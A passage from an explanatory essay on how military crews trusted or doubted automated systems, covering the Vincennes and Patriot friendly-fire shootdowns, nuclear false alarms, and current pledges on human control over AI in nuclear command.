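A change of track number may have added to the confusion. The Vincennes first tracked the airliner as 4474, but the frigate USS Sides reported the same aircraft as 4131, and that number replaced 4474. A British ship's data link then gave 4474 to a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away. About two minutes before the shot, someone at a console called up 4474 for five seconds and would have seen an aircraft flying at 448 knots. The Vincennes later reported its supposed F-14 at 445 knots, when the airliner was doing about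 385. Fogarty concluded that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, but someone could still have used the old number by mistake. The similar speeds suggest that this may have happened, but the friendly aircraft was at 11,900 feet, so the mistake would not explain the low altitudes that the crew remembered.

The Vincennes sent five warnings on a military distress frequency and four on the international one, and received no reply. The airliner's pilots were busy with their climb and two air traffic control centers, and Fogarty thought they were probably not listening to the international frequency. The warnings also did not make clear which aircraft the ship was addressing, so any pilot who heard one would have had difficulty telling whether it was meant for them.

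Rogers had known of a possible air threat for about three minutes and forty seconds when he fired, and he spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats. One gun had jammed, so the ship made a hard turn at 30 knots to bring the other to bear, which threw books and equipment to the floor. He kept his display on the boats and relied on a trusted officer beside him for the air picture.

Rogers himself had introduced that arrangement on the ship for the Gulf. It left the officer who normally coordinated air defense working largely as a console operator, and it removed a second check on what the captain heard. The trusted officer could have seen the airliner's true altitude on his console, but he passed on the report of a descent without looking because, he said, "I had no reason to doubt them". The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported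 that the Pentagon faulted him for inadequate checking.

### Misplaced trust or ignored data

Aegis showed a climbing aircraft with a civilian code and did not advise the crew to fire. The claims that persuaded Rogers were spoken by people, so the accident was not a clear case of automation bias. It can still be read as misplaced trust in a machine. The best evidence for this is the IFF control box, whose design encouraged the operator to assume that a code on its display belonged to the aircraft he had selected. The label "assumed enemy" also meant that the airliner was presumed hostile before anyone had looked at it.

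Kahn and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, writing that Aegis worked correctly and identified the plane as a civilian aircraft climbing after takeoff, but that the crew did not seem to recognize the information. *What is Human in Judgment?*, which Lauren Kahn wrote with Michael Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin, goes further, saying the crew "rejected this output". It treats the case as an example of harm from algorithm aversion, the rejection of correct machine advice. The later paper cites the earlier one for this account, so they are not independent sources.

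The tapes support part of their case. Aegis tracked the aircraft accurately, and Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had used only the system's information. But the system did not identify the aircraft as an airliner, and its radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft".

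The civilian IFF code did not settle whether the aircraft was an airliner, because Iranian military aircraft had used every IFF mode and had sometimes followed civilian routes. In the system's records, the track was designated "tactically significant" a minute or two after takeoff, and its identity changed from assumed enemy to F-14. Aegis held data consistent with an airliner, but a person still had to draw that conclusion.

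It is also doubtful that the crew rejected the data, because they may not have seen it. The computers that ran the displays kept no recoverable record of what Rogers and his two main advisers did at their consoles. General Crist believed that the officer beside Rogers never checked the altitude. If so, the officer did not check because he trusted his colleagues. That is a different failure from distrusting the machine's advice, and training him to trust algorithms more would not have corrected it.

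Senior officers disagreed about whether a correct altitude report would have saved the airliner. Crist thought the report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe thought it unlikely that it had been decisive, because an unidentified aircraft from a military airfield was still approaching the ship and ignoring its warnings. Crist's view seems more plausible. Rogers had already let the aircraft pass the 20-mile line because it was emitting no military radar signals, so he was still responding to evidence. Investigators also called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft has no hostile intent.

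Evidence of trust in Aegis is clearer one level above the ship. The task force commander, aboard a ship in port at Bahrain, could have forbidden the shot, but he had no usable live data link and could not check the claim about an F-14. Fogarty attributed the commander's agreement to the information in his headquarters, his confidence in Rogers and his confidence "in the capability of the AEGIS system". The commander resembles the uninformed superior in Aghion and Tirole's model of authority. But he acted on a report from a human crew, and his faith in Aegis led him to credit that report with an accuracy that only the radar data had.

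The case shows that a superior can consent to the use of force without any independent check. It cannot show whether such consent was becoming more common, because an accident report covers only one day. Investigators also start from a disaster, so they do not count the days when a superior consented in the same way and no harm followed. Showing this drift would require comparable records of refusals and corrections over several years.

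In its one count of routine behavior, the investigation found that American ships in the Gulf issued 150 radio challenges to aircraft in the month before the accident, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. Crews may have learned from this that the aircraft they challenged were almost always military, although one month's figures cannot show a trend. The missile launch itself is weak evidence of gradual automation. Aegis could fire without a human order, but on 3 July an officer pressed buttons on a console and a captain turned a key.

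### Training and displays after 1988

The investigators wanted the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large screens and to find a way to make the IFF listening distance follow the selected aircraft. They also suggested missile exercises in which some target drones flew like airliners near simulated enemies. Crowe, who had visited a mock-up of the ship's control room, wanted the vital facts separated from the rest so that a captain would not have to look back and forth between displays.

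The Office of Naval Research then sponsored a longer program, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). Johnston and Paris, two researchers at a Navy training center, trace it to the accidents involving the Vincennes and the Stark. TADMUS researchers developed training in advance exposure to stress, team leadership, and critical thinking. All three improved performance in experiments. The critical thinking training is the most relevant to the Vincennes, because people who have practiced questioning their first explanation may notice sooner that an aircraft they believe is a diving fighter is actually climbing.

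Other researchers in the program worked on displays. In *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly describe using theories of decision making to design a decision support system. The prototype brought together the data needed for each critical task and let officers compare several explanations of the same track. An officer aboard the Vincennes who saw "F-14" and "airliner" side by side would have had to judge which one matched the climb and the civilian code.

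According to Smith, a researcher at a Navy laboratory in San Diego, the program showed in its first seven years that training and decision support each affected how well combat teams performed. In its last two years, it tested the two together. These results came from research teams and simulated air attacks, so they are evidence that the methods can work, but weaker evidence that accidents at sea became rarer.

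The new display also did more than earlier systems. SAGE combined reports and Aegis labeled tracks, but the TADMUS prototype constructed explanations of the evidence and prompted officers about the responses required of them. The crew had made the fatal mistake even though Aegis had the correct altitude, and the Navy responded in part by developing a computer system to help officers interpret such data.

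## Patriot and the friendly aircraft shot down in 2003

At the start of the Iraq war in 2003, American soldiers operating Patriot, the US Army's main defense against aircraft and missiles, shot down two friendly aircraft because they believed what was on their screens. Fifteen years earlier, the crew of the Vincennes had accurate radar data but believed something else. The Army asked its own psychologists how the Patriot crews had come to trust the system so much, and they traced the causes back more than twenty years. Patriot is therefore better evidence about gradual change than the Vincennes investigation, which covered one morning in the Gulf.

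### What Patriot leaves to its crew

Patriot's computer sorts the objects its radar tracks into classes, such as aircraft, ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. It compares each object's flight path and other characteristics with criteria that people programmed, and it takes into account whether the object answers an IFF query. Two soldiers in a truck-mounted cabin watch the results.

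Kahn and colleagues describe a choice of whether the soldiers or the computer identify each track, in addition to the choice of who fires. In the semi-automatic engagement mode, the computer then ranks the threats and a soldier must authorize each shot, which is roughly level 5 on the ten-level scale of automation. In automatic mode, a soldier can only halt a shot, which is roughly level 6. Even a semi-automatic shot can rest entirely on the computer's classification if the soldier cannot check the track's label.

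Hawley (2017) recalls in *Patriot Wars* that one of the manufacturer's engineers told him the company had adapted the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an American anti-missile system of the 1970s. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. Safeguard was designed to stop the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where friendly aircraft do not fly, whereas Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where they do. Early studies by Hawley and others suggested that the automatic mode's rules were too brittle for use against aircraft, meaning that they handled unusual or ambiguous cases badly. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use the automatic mode.

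### Ballistic missiles and the new default

Upgrades from 1988 onwards gave Patriot a limited ability to hit short-range ballistic missiles, and crews used it against Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War. A missile flying at three times the speed of sound covers about 60 kilometers in a minute, while a jet at 900 kilometers an hour covers 15. Hawley writes that such an engagement is too complex and too fast for a person to approve each step, so crews switched to automatic mode. There were stories of near misses with friendly aircraft, but none ended in a shootdown. After the war, the Army was convinced that automatic mode worked. By 2002, according to Kahn and colleagues, official guidance made it the default. Over the same period, Hawley says, the Army staffed the crews with less experienced people and trained them less.

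Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, wrote that developers and users had "edged into" this situation "by degrees". (MANPRINT is the Army's program for designing equipment around the people who use it.) As each upgrade added automation to deal with harder threats, the crew's work changed from manual to supervisory control. The change was partly planned, since someone wrote the 2002 guidance and units chose which mode to use. But the Army apparently never decided that settings suited to a missile attack should also apply when many friendly aircraft were flying.

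### The Tornado, the F-16 and the F/A-18

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq began descending towards an air base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery was watching for ballistic missiles. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered many models from around the world, and the jet's descent happened to fit them. The soldiers saw a symbol indicating that a missile was coming straight at them.

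The Patriot crew queried the jet by IFF (identification friend or foe) and got no reply. The battery could send encrypted queries, but the jet's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, which the battery did not have loaded. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery and had little information about the wider air picture.

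The soldiers had about one minute to decide according to the Ministry of Defence, but less than ten seconds according to Hawley. The two may have measured from different points. The soldiers accepted the label and fired, and their missile killed both crew members. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators found no negligence and concluded that the soldiers had fired in "perceived self-defense". The British inquiry thought that the computer would probably have reclassified the jet if the soldiers had waited, because its flight path was changing. The soldiers' training had taught them to engage early.

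On 24 March, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of the Iraqi city of Najaf. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* described the lock as preparation for a launch. The pilot thought the battery was an enemy one and fired a radar-seeking missile at it. Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* reported that the missile damaged the radar but hurt no Americans. The only clear human decision is the pilot's. It is less clear how the battery had classified the F-16, whether IFF was working, or how many seconds remained before a launch. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) says, without naming a source, that the soldiers had taken cover from mortar fire and left Patriot on automatic, which would mean that nobody was in a position to stop it from firing.

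After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before Patriot fired, so units kept it in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby. This precaution failed on 2 April, when two Navy F/A-18s were returning to their carrier over central Iraq. A battery reported one of them as a ballistic missile, and the battalion's command post accepted the report. Seconds later, another battery, nearer the front, also identified a missile and concluded that it was itself the target. According to the official summary, quoted in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident".

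But those reports may have had a single cause. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on software in military accidents, describes how Patriot radars close together that tracked the same aircraft could produce a false missile track. The state of the jet's IFF probably mattered less than in the Tornado's case, since soldiers wouldn't expect a ballistic missile to answer an IFF query. According to *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a television report based partly on unnamed sources, the soldiers could also have pressed a tab to check whether the object was flying at the speed of a missile or a jet. Two interceptors had launched before anyone did so.

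Accounts differ on whether anyone ordered the launch. The Washington Post reports that the command post did. Hawley writes that the officer in charge there ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. The officer did not know, or did not remember, that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. Riggs also describes an order to ready the launchers, followed by an automatic launch. The interceptor used its own seeker to search for a missile, found the jet and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. If Hawley is right, nobody chose to fire, and the shot was set off by readying the launchers, a step that commanders had added as a safeguard.

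### Two wrong shots in eleven

The Army Research Laboratory puts these errors at 18 percent of engagements. Hawley counts eleven engagements by American Patriot units in the war, nine against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. *Machine Failing* gives 25 percent, or three of twelve, because it includes the F-16 incident, in which Patriot did not fire.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted 41,000 coalition flights during the 30 days of the war. Patriot shot down about one in 20,000 of them, so neither figure means that it mistook a fifth or a quarter of friendly aircraft for enemies. Two of its eleven shots were wrong because there were only nine enemy missiles to shoot at. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and the crews had made the same two mistakes, those would have been about 0.2 percent of engagements. A largely automatic system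 makes sense for a missile attack on that scale, but in Iraq there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

The panel considered Patriot's missile defense a substantial success, with eight confirmed interceptions and one probable. It attributed the friendly losses to three shortfalls. First, encrypted IFF (identification friend or foe) had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the panel was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. Second, the Army's batteries, the Air Force's radar planes and the Navy's ships did not share a reliable air picture, so a battery could be "very much alone". Third, Patriot's software, displays and operating rules gave the crews too little control for such crowded skies.

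### Supervisors who could not judge

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the head of the Army's air defense branch, asked the Army Research Laboratory to investigate what he called the crews' "absolute trust in automation". Hawley led the work. He traced the problem first to the designers, who automated whatever they could and left the remaining tasks to soldiers without checking whether people could do them. The soldiers became supervisors who had to step in when the computer was wrong. That takes more expertise than manual work, because a supervisor has to understand how the software classifies tracks and where it is likely to fail.

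Patriot's crews lacked that expertise. Operational tests had shown that the computer misclassified tracks, but the developers never fully corrected the fault and the training did not cover it. Soldiers practiced fixed drills, and their units judged readiness by how well soldiers performed those drills. The Army's board of inquiry called Patriot "too lethal" for crews with such limited training.

Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". The battery that fired on the Tornado fits this description. Its soldiers formally made the decision to fire, but they had almost no independent information about the track. They could have waited, but everything they had learned discouraged waiting.

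*Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) defines positive human control as requiring that a decision to shoot or hold fire come from conscious problem solving. By 2017, Hawley thought officials were satisfied with little more than "a warm body" at the controls.

Accident inquiries often make a disaster look more predictable than it was. That criticism applies less to Hawley, because he had warned the Army about automatic operation in an unpublished paper in 1992. One of the lead investigators later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq. The laboratory published a version of it after the war in *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005). Hawley's account may still be biased, because the Army had ignored his advice.

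*Machine Failing* puts more of the blame on how the Pentagon buys software. Contractors settle the requirements first, and soldiers try the product near the end, when redesigning it costs too much. The article's clearest example is a timing error in Patriot's software that let a Scud through in 1991, killing 28 American soldiers. Specialists had already written a correction, but they had not hurried it to the front because they didn't expect crews to run the computer that long without a restart. Hawley criticizes the same purchasing system, and the two explanations differ mainly on what training could have achieved. *Machine Failing* questions whether more experienced crews would have had the time or the information to overrule a wrong label.

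### What the Army changed

Hawley and his colleagues spent another five years helping the Army put their advice into practice. Hawley describes uneven results in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) and in his two longer accounts.

| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| Air Force approval for every Patriot shot | In force immediately after the F/A-18 was lost, and still in force in 2017 |
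| "Weapon Safe", a setting that requires a soldier's explicit consent to each engagement | Added to Patriot |
| A larger command post, similar to the control room of an Aegis cruiser | Tested with new software, but friendly shootdowns were still "all-too-frequent" in the test |
| Lessons based on the 2003 errors | Added, and soldiers now learn to question the computer's labels, but courses are not much longer |
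| Training built around expertise instead of drills | A trial went well, but the Army did not reorganize its courses |
| Longer service in the same crew | Personnel rules still moved soldiers on before they became proficient |

The first of these remedies restored human control, but Hawley thinks it effectively took Patriot out of the war, because ballistic missiles often arrive too soon for anyone to obtain the Air Force's approval. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at the areas Patriot was defending. Weapon Safe was a more practical compromise, and it moved Patriot back down the scale of automation. An armed force can therefore reverse a shift towards automatic operation, at least in the software. Changing how people were trained and how long they stayed in a job was harder.

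### Similar technology in the Navy

Kahn and colleagues conclude that an organization's training and rules affect how far its people defer to a machine. They compare Patriot crews with crews on Aegis ships, where several qualified sailors help identify a track and can do so by hand even in an automatic setting. The Patriot cabin had two soldiers, and their default was the automatic mode.

That is plausible, but the comparison is weak evidence for it. It compares one Navy accident with the Army's errors in one war, without accident rates for either service. The tasks also differed, since the captain of the Vincennes had more than three minutes to judge an aircraft and a far larger team to help him. As evidence of the Navy's caution, Kahn and colleagues quote a warning from a 1991 training manual that IFF equipment may malfunction. But the Navy issued the manual three years after the Vincennes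 accident, so the warning may reflect a lesson from the accident rather than an older habit. Under the same manual, sailors who are short of time and have no correct IFF reply "must assume that the contact is an enemy".

An accident in 2024 also shows the limits of the Navy's approach. On 22 December, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg was protecting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea, where Yemen's Houthi movement was attacking the ships. According to The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*, the carrier's strike group had shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones, and there were reports of more drones in the air. As the carrier's own jets returned, the Gettysburg fired at two of them within about a minute. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that one missile hit a jet, whose crew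 ejected, and the other missed. The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

According to Task & Purpose, investigators called the accident "preventable" and thought that physical and psychological factors might have impaired the sailors' understanding of events. They found that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. Relying more on human judgment does not help much when the humans have lost track of what is happening. The finding does not by itself establish whether the crew trusted a wrong label, as in the Patriot accidents, or overlooked a correct one, as on the Vincennes.

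### Whether decades of use reduced human control

Bode and Tom Watts studied 28 air defense systems and argue that decades of operating them have incrementally reduced human control over the use of force. Patriot's history fits their argument well, since crews went from authorizing each shot to supervising an automatic process, and official guidance eventually treated that as normal.

Riggs describes several occasions, left out of the accident inquiries, when a crew correctly held its fire. Before the invasion, an employee of the manufacturer burst into a command post in Kuwait shouting "Don't shoot!", and soldiers said they had nearly shot down a Navy jet. On the night White died, a third battery about 100 miles further south saw the other F/A-18 as a missile and received an order to launch. Its officers waited, checked the flight data and did not fire. The next day, the battery that had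 shot down White's jet saw fifteen missiles on its screen at once. It had lost contact with the command post and had authority to fire, but its officers no longer trusted the display and held their fire.

Riggs also reports that Patriot radars showed hundreds of false missile tracks during the war. Only one of the eleven engagements, the shot at White's jet, seems to have resulted from such a track. This suggests that crews did not simply fire at whatever the computer labeled as a missile, although it does not prove that soldiers caught all the other false tracks, since some may have vanished or never met the criteria for firing. The battery that spared the second F/A-18 had similar equipment to the one that fired at White's jet and faced similar false tracks on the same night, but it was further from the front and had more time to look. That extra time may explain much of the difference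 in how the two batteries acted.

Another reply to Bode and Watts is that nobody can defend against missiles by hand. Hawley and colleagues, writing after the accidents, considered modern air defense "simply too demanding" for any approach without automation. In 2017, Hawley still held that a mass missile attack calls for near-autonomous operation, and that a crew that interferes too much could let missiles through. Automation gave armies a new ability to defend against ballistic missiles, so it took little control away from anyone there. The argument about lost control is much stronger for aircraft, which crews had once judged for themselves. Crews lost much of that role when the Army made a mode for fighting missiles its default.

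Patriot units had data recorders that could have helped show how often crews rejected a false track. According to Riggs, none of the recorders in the battalion that shot down White's jet were working.

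## Nuclear early warning and the minutes left to decide

The soldiers who fired on the Tornado in 2003 had at most about a minute to judge the symbol on their screen. An American president warned of a nuclear attack would have somewhat longer, though probably less than ten minutes. Yet officers who watch for nuclear attacks have repeatedly rejected false warnings from computers. Declassified memos from 1979 and 1980 record what the computers displayed, what the officers knew from other sources and how they found the mistakes.

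### From launch to decision

The first sign of an attack would come from American satellites. They detect the heat of a large rocket engine almost instantly and send the data to three command centers, according to *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025). One belongs to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which the United States and Canada run together. The others are the headquarters of US Strategic Command, which controls the nuclear forces, and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon.

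Ground radars then look for the missiles themselves. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) calls this check "dual phenomenology", meaning the assessment uses two independent sources that rely on different physical principles. Different kinds of sensor are prone to different errors. For example, echoes from the moon can cause a false alarm in a radar but not in an infrared satellite. In 1960 such echoes led a radar in Greenland to generate a report of a missile attack, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents.

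While the data come in, officers hold a conference call and add increasingly senior people as the evidence grows, ending with the president. In a massive surprise attack, they would probably bring in the president at once. The table combines Knight-Boyle's figures with flight times from a Congressional Research Service paper on launch authority.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch | Almost at once |
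| Warning teams make a first assessment and may alert the president | Within minutes of launch |
| Radars detect long-range missiles in flight | About 10 minutes after launch |
| The president hears the options and decides | Less than 10 minutes |
| The command center sends the order | About 1 minute |
| Land-based missiles leave their silos | As little as 2 minutes after crews receive the order |
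| Enemy warheads arrive | About 30 minutes after launch from Russia, or 15 from a submarine near the coast |

If sending the order and launching take three minutes, an attack from Russia leaves 27 minutes for everything else, while an attack from a nearby submarine leaves only 12. The shorter figure matters more because, as Senators Hart and Goldwater pointed out in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), submarine missiles could destroy many of the command posts and ground sensors first. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes how, on 3 October 1979, a radar detected an old rocket body falling out of orbit and reported it as a submarine missile off Oregon. William Odom, a military assistant at the White House, wondered "how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

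Flight time determines when the warheads arrive, but a president has to decide before then only to keep the option of launch on warning, which means firing nuclear weapons on sensor evidence of an attack before any warhead lands. Missiles in silos cannot move, so a president who waits may lose them. Once launched, they cannot be recalled. Submarines at sea might survive the attack, and bombers could leave their bases before the warheads arrived. A president willing to retaliate with those forces alone could wait to see whether any warheads exploded.

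Insiders have argued about the option since the 1970s. According to the National Security Archive (2019), the science adviser Richard Garwin thought it would strengthen deterrence, while Fred Iklé, later a Reagan administration official, denounced it in the press. Its defenders say a president can always choose to wait and would be unlikely to interpret an ambiguous warning as an all-out attack. Nothing forces a president to launch, but the whole system exists to make a launch possible in time. Knight-Boyle argues that the threat of losing the silo missiles may predispose a president to fire them.

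### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. Software that simulated a Soviet attack was being used to test NORAD's computers, and the simulation somehow reached the live display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be reproduced. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded a training tape by mistake, which *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* calls a distortion.

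The NORAD staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false. But the satellites and some radars also sent data to other command posts, bypassing NORAD's computers. Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, described the response in a secret memo to President Carter, included in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). Within a minute, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed contradictions. The satellites were working normally and showed no launches, and the radars showed no submarine missiles. A conference of senior officers judged the alarm false in less than six minutes, although the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight.

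Meanwhile, ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without him aboard. Kimball (2019) writes that American bombers and missiles went on full alert, but Brown told Carter in a secret memo that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear force. Brown had an interest in reassuring the president, but his memo is probably the better source because it was secret and Carter could check it.

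The following year, one faulty component caused three alarms in ten days. According to another memo from Brown to Carter, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds on 28 May. Early on 3 June, it showed two missiles, then 200, and a few minutes later 2,020. Twelve minutes after the first false reading that morning, the Pentagon's screen also showed 200 missiles, and soon afterwards 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly all landed.

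NORAD's own screens showed nothing unusual. To test its lines, NORAD continuously sent the other command posts messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with the number of missiles set to zero. A failed circuit was replacing some of the zeros with 2s. According to Hart and Goldwater, every command post concluded within minutes that the data were wrong because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of an attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers.

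The officers had less control over the precautions. SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers on any indication of an attack, so crews went to their aircraft and started the engines. At the Pentagon, the duty officer called a conference of senior officers to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But under the procedures, such a conference required the Pacific Command's airborne command post to prepare for takeoff, and it took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat. These steps were reversible, but standing procedures triggered them even though no command post had concluded that an attack was under way. When journalists asked whether Soviet officers might see an American alert and respond with one of their own, a Pentagon official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

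Engineers installed a program to catch the fault if it returned. The fault returned on 6 June, but the program did not catch it in time to stop SAC from starting its engines again. NORAD then changed the test messages so they no longer looked like attack warnings. SAC told its duty officer to compare NORAD's messages with the direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers.

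Robert Gates, later Secretary of Defense, wrote that Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, to report 250 missiles and then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when Odom told him that other warning systems showed no launches. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* dates this to November 1979, but Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980, which fits the hour and the numbers better. Gates had the story secondhand, but if it is accurate, the White House was told the number of missiles before it was told of any doubts, even though Brown wrote that the duty officers had suspected a false alarm from the beginning.

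Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war. Congress's auditors, the GAO, testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both can be right, since bombers nearly took off but no one was close to ordering a launch.

### Petrov and the Soviet satellites

The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 was harder to recognize as false because the error came from the sensor itself. A new satellite system misidentified sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket exhaust and reported one missile launch from the United States, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the center that received the satellite data, told his superiors that the alarm was false. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that members of the Soviet leadership, military and intelligence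 services feared a Western first strike that year.

Petrov had less to go on than the American officers. Ground radars could not detect missiles until they rose above the horizon, so the lack of radar detections was not yet evidence of a false alarm. In interviews years later, he said he had doubted the alarm because nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles and because he did not trust such a new system. He remembered thinking the odds that it was real were about even. The account depends largely on his memory, and officers above him would still have had to decide on any launch. But his reasons for doubt could easily have been weaker. If the reflections had looked like 500 launches, the attack would not have seemed too small to be real, and after ten years of reliable service he would have had less reason to distrust the system.

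Hart and Goldwater also counted how often American officers had to assess doubtful signals. In the 18 months to June 1980, command posts held 3,703 routine conferences, many of them about harmless heat sources, and another 147 about detections that might have threatened North America. They held four at the next level, which brings in senior officers, and had never held one at the level that includes the president. This is good evidence that people with independent data can overrule a machine under pressure.

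How a false alert ended is weaker evidence of how one would end during a crisis. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* summarizes the work of Stanford professor Scott Sagan, who argues that a false alert could have ended worse if it had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious political tension. Such a coincidence was possible, since in March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and the projected path of one included part of North America.

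### How often an alarm would be genuine

After the 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev told Carter that such errors must be excluded, "not 99, but all 100 per cent", as quoted in the AI Incident Database. No warning system can meet that standard. Because attacks are so rare, most alarms can be false even in a system that would detect almost every attack.

Suppose the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000, and the system detects 99 percent of attacks and gives one false alarm a year. Over 100,000 days, or about 274 years, it would give an average of 274 false alarms and 0.99 genuine ones. The chance that any one alarm is genuine is therefore 0.99 / (0.99 + 274), or about 0.4 percent. If engineers make false alarms a hundred times rarer, there will be an average of 2.74 in the same period, and the chance rises to 0.99 / (0.99 + 2.74), or about 27 percent.

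Officers would be right to take the improved system's alarms far more seriously, but nearly three in four would still be false. Officers would also have less chance to learn this from experience. Someone who spends a decade in the job will probably see several false alarms if they happen once a year, but most officers will never see one if they happen once a century. If an alarm does come, most officers will have no experience of the system being wrong.

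A second sensor can provide the hundredfold improvement. If radars confirm nearly all real attacks but only one in a hundred of the satellites' false alarms, about 27 percent of the alarms they confirm are real. This works only if the two sensors fail independently. The faults of 1979 and 1980 arose in computers and communications equipment that handled data from both, so they could produce false warnings that seemed to come from several sensors at once.

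The model also uses the same chance of attack for every day, although an attack is much more likely in a crisis. The table shows the effect of raising the daily chance to 1 in 1,000.

| Daily chance of attack | Alarms that are genuine, with one false alarm a year | Alarms that are genuine, with one false alarm a century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4% | 27% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 27% | 97% |

False alarms may become more common in a crisis, when both sides move their forces and an enemy may try to deceive the sensors. Knight-Boyle expects the risk of cyberattack to grow as the United States replaces old equipment that had no connection to the internet. The model omits what an alarm looks like, which was Petrov's main clue, and the possibility of a real missile fired in a test or by accident. Nobody knows the true chance of an attack, and the model also omits the consequences of a mistake.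 Even if an alarm is 97 percent likely to be genuine, a president who launches at once has a 3 percent chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake, while one who waits risks losing the silo missiles but probably not the submarines.

### What the pledges on human control cover

The United States is replacing much of its nuclear command system. The *Defense Primer* cites an estimate that the system has about 250 parts and that maintaining and modernizing them will cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) notes that the warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track launches, and that AI could improve how they process, verify and present information. General Anthony Cotton, as head of Strategic Command, said that it would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" while keeping a human in the loop. According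 to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, AI is already being integrated into nuclear systems without the safeguards needed to manage it. These statements are too general to show how far AI already shapes the assessment that would reach a president.

The best-known pledge covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over that decision. Both countries could keep this pledge while using software to detect an attack, judge whether it is genuine and recommend a response. Amoroso and colleagues point out that nuclear states have not ruled out AI for such tasks, including choosing how to respond to a nuclear threat.

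American policy goes further on paper. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a government statement of nuclear policy, committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" should cover warning and advice. Congress used narrower terms in its defense act for fiscal year 2025. The act states that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, and it mentions the functioning of weapons, the validation of orders and the human actions needed to carry them out, but not warning. Even the review's broader commitment does not specify what the human must do or whether that person needs information from outside the AI system.

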